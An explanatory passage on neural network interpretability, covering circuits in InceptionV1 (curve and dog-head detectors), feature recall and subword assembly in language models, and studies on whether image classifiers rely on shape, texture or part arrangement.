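The first five layers of InceptionV1 contain 1,056 neurons and lead from pixels to crude detectors for small heads.

Most neurons in the first layer are either edge filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour meets another. The edge filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. They are messier than their equivalents in other networks, perhaps because the error signal reached this layer only weakly during training.

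Second-layer neurons take input from one grid position at a time, so they can mix the first-layer features at that position but cannot arrange features in space. A typical neuron in this layer adds up several edge filters of similar orientation, including both members of an opposite-sign pair. Like the earlier example with two mirrored edge detectors, it responds whichever side of the edge is bright, but it also tolerates small shifts in the edge's position.

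The third layer, which has 3×3 filters, is the first to respond to how simpler features are arranged. About a quarter of its neurons respond more strongly to a single long line than to the short striped pattern that most excites an edge filter. Others respond to corners or to tiny curves made of short edge segments, and one responds to a very small circle. These detectors are still imprecise and respond moderately to incomplete versions of their patterns. For example, a line detector responds moderately to a curve that runs alongside its line for a short distance.

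In the fourth layer, early curve detectors and the circle detector combine into detectors for small circles and eyes. Line detectors combine into triangle detectors, whose name can mislead readers about their use. Later layers seem to use them mostly as general detectors for several edges at once, or as one of many cues to the outline of a convex object, and hardly ever to detect triangles.

The fifth layer, mixed3b, has detectors for the boundaries of objects. They combine several cues, including a change of colour and a change from fine detail to smoothness, and mostly respond regardless of the direction of the change. The same layer has detectors for spirals, for fur that parts like hair on a head, and for crude heads. It also still has simple colour detectors, so features become more complex from layer to layer only on average. Many of its neurons can't be described briefly, including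 some that respond to certain animal body parts but also to many other things.

These are the best-understood layers of an unusually well-studied network. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including around 80% of those in the early layers. Researchers also sort the neurons into families such as "lines" and "curves" partly for convenience.

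### How small curves make a larger curve

The curve detectors in mixed3b take most of their input from line detectors and smaller curve detectors in the layer below. A 5×5 grid of weights, one for each position, links each pair of neurons. Olah and colleagues examined these grids directly.

When a small curve detector and a large one have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form an arc in the shape of the large curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The large detector is therefore excited most when small curves line up with the direction of the large curve at each point. When the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are stronger at the end of the arc where the small curve fits better. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative.

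The negative weights help keep the large detector from responding to straight lines. Suppose the arc passes through five grid positions. At each one, the large detector gives a weight of 1 to small curves that bend the right way and −1 to small curves that bend the opposite way, and its bias is −2. A matching curve gives 5 − 2 = 3. A straight line that touches the arc at three positions might half-excite both kinds of small curve detector there, since it resembles each kind of curve equally. The total is then 1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −2, so the output is 0. Without the inhibition, a longer or stronger line could activate the detector.

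The grids for differently oriented curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, so an explanation of one circuit largely covers the whole family. This made it feasible to build the handmade copy used in the last of the seven tests. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. At each stage, the program placed positive weights along the tangent of the shape to be detected. Edge filters combine into detectors for short lines, which combine into detectors for longer lines and small curves, and these combine into detectors for the full curves.

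The copy behaves much like the original on drawn curves but works less well with varied colours and textures. This suggests that the rule captures how the network handles shape, and that some of the many smaller, unexplained weights make the detectors work on real photographs. The 5×5 grids are also simplified, because Olah and colleagues multiplied together the two successive sets of weights that InceptionV1 uses for this step, ignoring the ReLU between them.

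### Union over cases: dogs facing left and right

ImageNet includes about a hundred kinds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for dog features. Some respond to a dog's head whichever way the head faces. Olah and colleagues found that the network does this in a more elaborate way than the easy method of ignoring position and responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They were somewhat surprised that gradient descent could learn it.

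Two mirrored pathways span three layers, one for left-facing heads and one for right-facing heads. At each stage, units in one pathway tend to inhibit their counterparts in the other. In the next layer, neurons with positive weights from both pathways respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The second-layer neurons that add up opposite-sign edge filters are a much simpler example of this.

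Having separate units for left-facing and right-facing dogs preserves the arrangement of the parts. In a dog that faces left, the head is to the left of the neck, and the unit for a left-facing head and neck responds to a head only on that side. A single unit for both directions would need positive weights for a head on either side of the neck, so it would respond more strongly to a neck with a head at each end than to a neck with one head.

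The mutual inhibition also makes the circuit behave partly like XOR. In an idealised version, the left pathway outputs ReLU(left − right), the right pathway outputs ReLU(right − left), and the top neuron adds them. The sum is 1 when there is evidence for only one direction and 0 when the evidence for both is equal, so contradictory evidence does not add up to a strong detection of a dog. The real circuit only approximates this, because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through routes that bypass both pathways.

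Editing a network tests the mechanisms that reading its weights can suggest. Olah reports that when the team removed the detector for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right. Unlike the seven tests of the curve detectors, this experiment measures the effect on the network's final output.

### Wheels below, windows above

The car detector that Olah and colleagues found in mixed4c, several layers further up, combines parts by position in much the same way as the toy face unit. It has positive weights for windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

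The next layer holds the car signal in superposition, spread over dog neurons, which makes the weights above that layer harder to interpret. Suppose one neuron outputs dog + 0.5 × car and another outputs only dog. If a neuron in the layer above has a weight of 2 from the first and −2 from the second, its total input is 2 × dog + car − 2 × dog = car, so the network has recovered a clean car signal. But someone who had labelled both lower neurons "dog detector" would see two large weights that seem to cancel, and no sign of the car signal. Interpreting a circuit correctly requires starting from the right features, which may be directions instead of individual neurons.

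### Feature recall

All the circuits above combine several features into one. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, argues that this account is incomplete. If a user asks a language model for a biography of the basketball player Michael Jordan, the prompt contains his name but none of the facts, so the facts have to come from the weights. Beckmann calls this process feature recall, in which an active feature triggers other features that the weights associate with it.

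Beckmann adapts an idealised example from earlier research, in which a model completes "Michael Jordan plays". Attention first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". There, a feedforward block applies two sets of weights with a nonlinear function between them. The first set acts as a logical AND, combining "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person. The nonlinear function suppresses weak false matches. The second set then adds associated features, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player", to the running representation. Attention carries these features to the last position, where the model predicts "basketball".

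A feature can also trigger associations that aren't facts about the world. A "bachelor" feature could trigger "unmarried", which is part of the word's meaning, and an incorrect association that the model had learned would work the same way. The same kind of weight could also connect a first name to a gender. Recall can happen outside text too. Beckmann suggests that in a network that classifies handwritten digits, a circle feature could trigger features for 0, 6, 8 and 9.

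The difficulty is that combination and recall can be the same calculation. Take two input features and three output features, connected by these weights:

| | Plays basketball | Chicago Bulls | Plays tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If "Michael Jordan" has an activation of 1 and "Serena Williams" has 0, one can calculate each output from its column. "Plays basketball" gets 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, and the other outputs get 1.5 and 0. Each column looks like a pattern for combining inputs. One can also multiply each row by its input and add the results: 1 × (2, 1.5, 0) + 0 × (0, 0, 2) = (2, 1.5, 0). Each row then looks like a stored list of associations. The outputs are identical because both methods carry out the same matrix multiplication.

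Beckmann sees two possible responses. One is to treat combination and recall as ways for people to interpret a network, each more helpful in some cases than in others. The other is to look for a measurable difference between trained connections that would make one description fit and the other not. For this Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio. For an output feature k that receives a weight wᵢₖ from each input feature i, it is:

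CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

This ratio is the size of the largest incoming weight divided by the sum of the sizes of all the incoming weights. For the face unit with three equal weights, it is 1/3, which suggests combination. For "plays basketball" in the small table, it is 2/2 = 1, which suggests recall.

That result does not hold for a larger table. If the table lists 400 basketball players and each triggers "plays basketball" with a weight of 2, the ratio falls to 2/800, or 0.0025. The formula would then classify a clear case of recall as combination, only because many people play basketball. Beckmann mentions a possible variant that multiplies each weight by its input's activation on a particular occasion. With only Michael Jordan active, this gives 1 again. But it also gives 1 for a neuron that takes the union of left-facing and right-facing dog heads, since a photograph of one dog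 normally activates only one of the two pathways. Whether that is a mistake depends on what recall means, since going from "left-facing dog head" to "dog head" is not so different from going from "bachelor" to "unmarried".

Another problem is that the ratio depends on the raw size of the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer transformer as direct connections between tokens, features and predictions. When the model has read "IN" near the end of the capitalised word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct next token is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight appears to be a side effect of squeezing many connections through a small shared representation, and other connections normally outweigh it. Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size.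 The largest weight into a feature therefore may not matter, and a ratio based on measured effects might be safer.

Researchers would also have to calculate the ratio for connections between features instead of neurons, so they would first need to extract the features. One method is a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce a feedforward block's output from its input. Beckmann proposes checking whether high ratios coincide with recognisable associations and whether the ratios in a trained model fall into two groups, but leaves both checks to future work. For now, recall is a useful way to describe some connections, but there is no evidence that networks contain two distinct kinds of connection.

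### Assembling words from pieces

Language models also have to assemble parts, because many words reach them as several tokens. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how a model combines these tokens. They split English words that are normally a single token, so "poor" became "po" and "or". They then compared the model's representations of the split and intact words in late layers, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match.

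In Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, "po" + "or" scored 0.91 as a representation of "poor", while "err" + "or" scored only 0.48 as a representation of "error". Both splits end in the same token, so any difference at that token must come from the previous one. Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the final token from successful splits into unsuccessful ones with the same ending. Doing this in the second layer alone moved the representation 53% of the way to the successful split's word, so "err" + "or" produced something closer to "poor".

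They then used pairs with the same first token, such as "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51). Copying the attention output now closed 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the second layer's feedforward block closed 53%. Attention brings in information about the earlier piece, and the feedforward block combines it with the current piece. As a control, the researchers repeated the attention experiment with ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", which do not have to merge into one word, and the effect was about an eighth as large.

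The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested. Longer words needed more layers, though not in proportion to their length. Llama 2 had closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words, counting layers from zero. The tokens in between passed information along. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word step by step before the whole word, so parts of words act as intermediate features much as small curves do.

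This could be combination or recall. Busigin and Pinter gradually scaled the feedforward block's output down to zero and found that the match with the intact word declined smoothly, from 0.95 to 0.78. They take this to rule out a discrete lookup, in which the block would either find the stored word or not. That inference seems too strong, because if the block did look up a stored list of numbers, halving those numbers would also produce a partial effect. Recall in Beckmann's sense is also smooth, because the strength of the trigger scales whatever it retrieves. The method only works for words that also exist as a single token, which excludes rare words and many proper names, so it is unclear whether models assemble those in the same way.

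### Reading weights in text models

The clearest weight-by-weight circuits for text come from models trained to be easy to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

One circuit, with nine connections, predicts closing quotation marks in Python code. A string of text in Python must close with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. Two neurons in the first feedforward block respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position, where its sign determines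 which mark the model predicts.

Another circuit predicts whether a list in the code should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far to estimate how deeply the lists are nested, and applies a threshold, much like a bias. Because the average shrinks as more text accumulates, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. The model did fail on them, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure is good evidence that they had understood the circuit, and the ordinary models' failure hints that they use a similar method.

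Individual weights are much harder to interpret in ordinary models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as interpretable only if its rule also held reliably on new text. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Even in the sparse models, most weights failed this test. Gao and colleagues also note that sparse models are very inefficient to train and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

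For ordinary models, researchers therefore usually trace connections between extracted features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are single neurons "in disguise". Others combine a few neurons. When one model was about to predict "red", two transcoder features corresponded to a mixture of a "red" neuron, a "colour" neuron that resolves the ambiguity, and several weaker neurons for fragments such as "rid" and "R". This single case is weak evidence, but it resembles the toy face unit in that several imprecise detectors together identify something that none of them identifies alone.

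A feature's effect also depends on the features above it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features in one model that both respond to the word "green" and favour similar next words. When researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed its answer from green to red, but suppressing the second made no difference. The second feature mainly feeds later features for the numerical colour codes used in web design. When the researchers asked about the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is the code for blue.

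## Whether networks go from edges to parts to whole faces

Introductions to deep learning often show grey images of short edges from a network's first layer, eyes and noses from its second, and whole faces from its third. The circuits in InceptionV1 show that a network can build curves from lines and dog heads from smaller parts. But they don't show whether other networks develop the same stages, or whether a network's answer depends on the parts being in the right places.

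### A network whose upper layers saw only faces

The well-known face images come from *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations* by Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009). They trained each layer separately to model its own input, with no categories to predict and no error signal from an output. For each image, the procedure computed the hidden units' activations, used them to regenerate the input, and adjusted the weights to make real inputs more probable and regenerated ones less so. Once a layer was trained, they froze its weights and used its activations as the input to the next layer.

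The first layer learned from photographs of natural scenes, and its 24 filters became edge detectors. Each filter produces a map about as large as the image, so the layer had roughly 24 times as many units as the image had pixels, and it could have modelled the input with useless detectors for single pixels. To discourage this, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, added a sparsity term to the training objective. It pushed each unit's average activation towards 0.003, which means that a unit is on about three times in a thousand. When they removed the term, the network did not learn oriented edges from the natural images.

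A second layer trained on the same scenes responded to contours, corners, angles and surface boundaries. To get facial parts, the researchers kept the edge layer and trained two new layers on up to 100 photographs from a single category. When the photographs showed faces, the second layer learned parts of faces and the third combined them into larger pieces and whole faces. When they showed cars, elephants or chairs, the new layers learned parts of those objects instead. The photographs had no labels showing where the objects or their parts were, but a person had selected them to show the same kind of object.

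Lee and colleagues also measured how well individual features distinguished faces, motorbikes and cars. They trained a separate network on each category and scored its features by the area under the precision-recall curve. For faces, a feature scores 1 if it responds more strongly to every face than to any car or motorbike. If the three categories are equally common, a feature unrelated to faces scores about 0.33.

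| Average score | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second layer | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Third layer | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Selectivity clearly rises with depth, but the test compares faces only with vehicles, so a unit that responds to a single eye could also score close to 1. Scrambled faces would have been a harder test. Another experiment gives better evidence about arrangement. The researchers blacked out the left half of some face photographs and let the third layer influence the second, which is possible because this network's connections work in both directions. In the examples they show, the second-layer units filled in the missing half, which requires some information about where facial parts belong.

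The network's design also helped to produce the three stages, because it set the scale of the features each layer could detect. Training determined which features each layer detected at that scale. With the filter sizes and pooling that the researchers chose, a first-layer unit covers a square 10 pixels wide, a second-layer unit about 39 pixels and a third-layer unit about 120. A first-layer unit therefore could not have detected a whole face of any reasonable size.

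Selectivity rose even without single-category training. When the researchers trained the upper layers on a mixture of faces, cars, motorbikes and aeroplanes, the second layer learned some parts specific to one category and some shared by several. The third layer's features were more specific to one kind of object. But four hand-picked categories are much less varied than an ordinary collection of pictures.

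### A face neuron from unlabelled video

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, tested whether a face detector would emerge from less carefully selected data. They noted that the earlier face images were aligned, similar to each other and from one category, which amounts to a degree of supervision. Their own training set had one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. An existing face detector found faces in fewer than 3% of 100,000 patches sampled from these frames.

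The network was a sparse autoencoder trained to reconstruct images rather than another network's activations. It had nine layers, arranged as three rounds of filtering, pooling and contrast adjustment, and about a billion weights. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

The researchers then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 new images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each neuron they tried 20 thresholds, counted any activation above the threshold as "face", and kept the best accuracy. They compared the best neuron with several alternatives:

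| Method | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best first-layer neuron | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 training-image patches used as filters | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% |

The best neuron's 81.7% accuracy means about 6,800 mistakes on this test, roughly half the 13,026 from always answering "no face". The researchers chose the neuron and its threshold using the same images they used to measure its accuracy, which inflates that accuracy. But the same search through a network with random weights reached only 67.0%, so selection explains little of the gain. The gap between the first layer and the best neuron also suggests that depth helped.

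The comparison with 72.5% is the most informative. The researchers used a face detector to remove every training image in which it found a face, then retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 72.5%, below that of a simple filter. The network therefore needed to see faces to develop its best face neuron, but it did not need them to be labeled.

The neuron was wrong on nearly one image in five, so the figure does not show that it was a good face detector by practical standards. The figure also does not separate missed faces from false alarms. The faces and the other images came from different collections, so some other difference between the collections may have helped the neuron tell them apart. Further tests make it more likely that the neuron responds to faces themselves. The test images that activated it most were faces, and when the researchers optimised an input image to activate it, the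 result was also a face. The neuron also kept responding to a small set of faces when their position, size and viewing angle changed.

Le and colleagues' face neuron supports the idea that networks learn units selective for whole faces, but their results don't show whether the network built it from eye and nose detectors. They did not trace the neuron's weights down through the layers, as Olah and colleagues later did for curves and dog heads. They also found neurons that detected cat faces and human bodies with accuracies of 74.8% and 76.7%, compared with 66.0% and 66.5% for the best neurons with random weights.

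### Projecting activations back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined the middle layers of a network that had learned from labels. It was an eight-layer variant of AlexNet, and they trained it to classify ImageNet photographs. To find out what had excited a neuron, they ran the network's operations in reverse:

1. They passed a photograph through the network and recorded which position in each pooling block held the largest value.
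2. They kept one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. They worked down towards the pixels. At each pooling layer, they put the value back in its recorded position and filled the rest of the block with zeros. They then applied ReLU and spread each activation over the positions below it in proportion to the filter's weights.

The edge detector from the beginning has weights in rows of (−1, 0, 1) and an activation of 3. Multiplying the weights by the activation gives rows of (−3, 0, 3), a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. For a neuron several layers up, the method repeats this step and adds up the overlapping patches.

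The recorded positions come from one photograph, so the result looks like a fragment of that photograph with the influential structures emphasised. It shows what contributed to one activation, but the neuron may also respond to other things. Zeiler and Fergus therefore displayed the nine strongest activations for each sampled feature map.

Second-layer maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Many third-layer maps responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and some responded to text. Fourth-layer maps were more specific to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth layer had maps for whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses. This hierarchy only roughly follows "edges, parts, faces", because textures and text occupy much of the middle. One fifth-layer map responded to photographs whose main objects had little in common,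 and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass behind them.

Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs to see which parts affected the network's classification. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and if a ball in the picture stayed visible, the classification changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer feature map responded to writing on the bodywork, but covering a wheel affected the classification most. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog. The most active feature in a late layer is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the output.

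They also tested whether the network responded similarly to the same facial part in different dogs. In five photographs, they masked the left eye, the right eye, the nose or random patches, and compared the resulting changes in activation between dogs. Lower scores mean more consistent changes. In the fifth layer, the facial parts scored between 0.067 and 0.079, while random patches scored 0.107. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the parts and 0.073 for random patches. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the middle of the network contains some information about facial parts, which becomes less distinct near the output.

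### Classifying without arrangement

LeCun and colleagues' 2015 review described later layers as detecting objects by combining familiar parts. A network that recognized objects this way should do badly if it could not relate one part to another. Brendel and Bethge (2019) built networks with this limitation in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*.

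BagNets are versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network in which each block adds its output to its input, with many of the 3×3 filters replaced by 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter does not widen the receptive field, so each unit in even the last convolutional layer responds to only a small patch of the image. A BagNet computes the evidence for every category in each patch separately and then averages it over the image, so the positions of the patches don't affect the result. Five loose wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real bicycle, because the network can't detect whether there is a frame between them.

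The BagNet's top five answers included the correct category 80.5% of the time when it used patches 17 pixels wide from images 224 pixels wide, which matches AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, this rose to 87.6%. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet without representing the overall shape of anything.

The patches are small, but they contain shapes as well as texture. Much of the BagNets' evidence came from the edges of objects and from animals' eyes and legs. They recognised flamingos by the beak, and a fish called the tench by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera.

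These results show what a restricted network can do, but an ordinary one might work differently, so Brendel and Bethge looked for similar behaviour in standard networks. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that preserves local patterns but destroys the layout. The accuracy of Simonyan and Zisserman's VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, whereas people find these images much harder to recognise. However, the algorithm matches statistics of hidden-layer activations, so it may preserve exactly the information that VGG-16 uses. It also does not work for some other network designs.

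In another test, researchers masked patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up evidence from separate patches, the effect of masking them all equals the sum of the individual effects. For VGG-16, the two were nearly equal when the patches were more than 30 pixels apart. The difference was larger for deeper and more accurate networks, so they combined information from distant parts of the image to some degree.

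### A cat with an elephant's skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the familiar view that networks combine simple features into increasingly complex shapes until they can recognise the object. They called this the shape hypothesis and compared it with the texture hypothesis, which holds that surface patterns such as fur or skin matter more than overall shape.

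To separate the two, they used an algorithm that redraws one photograph in the visual style of another. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the wrinkled skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to people and to four networks trained on ImageNet. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these are the percentages that matched the shape:

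| Observer | Answers matching the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1. If this result is right, a network can contain detectors for curves and well-arranged parts and still base its answer on the surface pattern. The circuits show what the network computes in intermediate steps, but many other features also contribute to its final answer.

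The percentages leave out answers that matched neither category, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. They had also tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had never seen such images in training, so their poor results might have had little to do with shape.

The ResNet-50 architecture can learn to rely on either texture or shape, depending on which one predicts the category in the training images. The researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the results. On the conflict images, its share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the network trained on the original photographs. BagNets could not adapt in this way. A BagNet with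 patches 9 pixels wide had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet but only 10% of the time on the repainted version, where ResNet-50 reached 79%.

### A face network that ignored the shape of the face

Faces are the most famous example of the idea that networks build from edges to parts to whole objects. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2018) tested a network trained only on faces. They used computer graphics to produce 26 million images of 2,000 invented people, varying each person's age, gender, expression, viewpoint and lighting. The network, a ten-layer ResNet, learned to identify the person in new images with more than 99.9% accuracy.

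The graphics program stored the three-dimensional shape of a face separately from its surface colouring, so the researchers could randomly change one without changing the other. They did this 10,000 times each for two of the people. The network still identified every face after changes to shape, but equally large changes to the colouring reduced its accuracy by about 55%. Making the shape changes several times larger produced grotesque faces that people would not accept as the same person, but the network still identified 97% of them correctly for one identity and 94% for the other.

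This is striking evidence against the idea that a face network must recognise people by the shapes of their features. But "texture" in the elephant-skin experiment meant a pattern that repeats across a surface, while here it means the colouring of a face, which includes the lips and everything else painted on the surface, in roughly the right arrangement. For one of the two identities, the colours around the mouth were among the properties that most affected the answer. So the network may well have relied on facial parts, though not on their three-dimensional form.

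Xu and colleagues found that activity in the layer just before the output still varied with many aspects of face shape, including the direction the face was turned. Only some of this information was related to the network's decision. The study covers one small network and two artificial faces, so it can't establish how face-recognition systems behave in general.

### Removing cues instead of mixing them

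In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion and make three criticisms of the conflict-image experiment. First, the textures carried colours and fragments of outlines from their source images. An image that combined a boat's shape with a chair's texture, for example, could contain recognisable bits of chair. Second, the algorithm spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the image contained more evidence for the texture category. Third, people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

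They also object to the logic of the test, because a network that chooses texture when the two cues conflict could still do well without texture. To measure how much a network depends on a cue, they removed the cue from ordinary photographs and checked how much accuracy was left. They smoothed away fine surface detail to suppress texture, converted images to grey to remove colour, and cut images into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape. A 3×3 grid, with tiles about 75 pixels wide, was meant to disrupt the overall shape but keep local shapes intact. A 6×6 grid, with tiles about 37 pixels wide, was meant to disrupt local shapes too.

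Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of written category names. The table gives the percentage of the original accuracy that remained after each change:

| Observer | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
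| ViT, a vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with captions | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The strongest part of the reply is that the standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy on images without most of their fine texture, but only 28% when the 6×6 shuffle broke up local shapes. Shuffling barely changes texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have kept much more of its accuracy.

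The comparison between 80% and 28% is less decisive, because the two changes were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce each cue, and that shuffling adds artificial edges between the tiles. These edges might confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape.

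Their result also conflicts less with the BagNet results than it first appears to. A patch 33 pixels wide fits inside a 37-pixel tile in only about 2% of positions, so after a 6×6 shuffle nearly every patch would contain a seam between unrelated pieces. A network that relied entirely on such patches would do badly too. The standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle, which uses larger tiles. Both studies are consistent with a network that needs intact pieces of an object but depends much less on how those pieces are arranged.

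People can perceive overall shape, yet they kept 97% of their accuracy after the 3×3 shuffle. The pieces were enough to tell 16 categories apart, especially since a ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with great confidence. The shuffle test shows that a network can classify images without the overall arrangement, but the network may still use the arrangement when it is available.

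Both the training method and the type of image made a large difference. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score on the 6×6 shuffle without changing its basic design. But EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24%, so newer models vary. When the researchers trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it generally depended more on colour, and when they trained it on aerial and satellite photographs, it depended more on texture. Fields and residential areas look like repeating patterns from above, so texture is a useful cue there.

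### Tests of the tests

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the conflict images. They asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in a sample of them. The participants' agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If people can't agree on what the texture is, it is hard to interpret a network's choice between texture and shape.

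They also criticise how researchers usually score the test. A network that correctly names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% gets the same ratio as one that manages 8% and 2%, although the second hardly recognises either. Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, presents each cue separately and gives it its own score, based on where the correct category comes in the network's full ranking: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. On this test, a supposedly texture-biased ResNet-50 used both cues about equally well. Texture accounted for 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

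The new test measures something slightly different, however. Kim and colleagues took shapes from categories with distinctive shapes, such as clocks and hourglasses, and textures from categories with distinctive textures, such as strawberries and brain coral. A balanced score shows that the network can use whichever cue is informative, but not which cue it would rely on for a cat, which has both a distinctive shape and distinctive fur. Among ResNet-50s with different training, the more accurate ones tended to score higher on both cues, so a network need not get worse at using one cue to get better at using the other.

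Kim and colleagues also have reservations about the shuffling experiments, which they argue do not adequately account for fine-grained texture. Researchers still disagree about how to measure texture, but the original claim of a strong, built-in texture bias now looks too simple.

Separate evidence about shape inside the network comes from vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes linear probes that predict from a patch's activations whether it belongs to the main object or the background. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary photographs for 25 models, then tested them without retraining after replacing the surfaces of both object and background with random textures or colours.

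For several models, the probes worked just as well on the altered images, so those probes can't have depended on the original textures. The probes also worked on artificial shapes that resembled no familiar object. They usually labelled a region as the object if the background surrounded it and, less reliably, if its outline bulged outwards. Probes on untrained copies of the networks did much worse, so the networks' design alone can't explain the results. Most models trained on ImageNet categories were less robust to the change of texture than models trained in other ways, which fits the earlier finding that training on category labels can reward the use of texture.

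This information was usually easiest to read from the middle layers, and in some models it declined towards the output. Probes on the earliest layers did reasonably well on photographs but performed at about chance on the artificial images, so they were probably detecting something that merely accompanies objects in photographs. A representation of the object's outline therefore emerges with depth, but the probes can't show whether the models use it for recognition. Separating an object from its background is also a different task from assembling a face from eyes and a mouth.

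### Which version survives

In convolutional networks, features generally do become larger in scale and more specific with depth, though part of this pattern is inevitable because receptive fields grow. The clearest evidence for the full sequence from edges to facial parts to faces comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained the upper layers of their network only on faces. Le and colleagues showed that a face-selective neuron can also develop from varied, unlabelled images, but they did not show that it develops through features for facial parts.

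For convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training, a more accurate sequence is edges, then a mixture of textures, curves and parts, then detectors for particular categories. These networks can represent how parts fit together, as the dog-head circuits in InceptionV1 do, but they can often reach the right answer from separate pieces. Newer training methods and some transformers bring performance on broken-up images closer to human performance. Neither shuffled-tile tests nor probes for an object's outline can establish whether those models do this by assembling parts into wholes.

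## Why training arrives at a hierarchy

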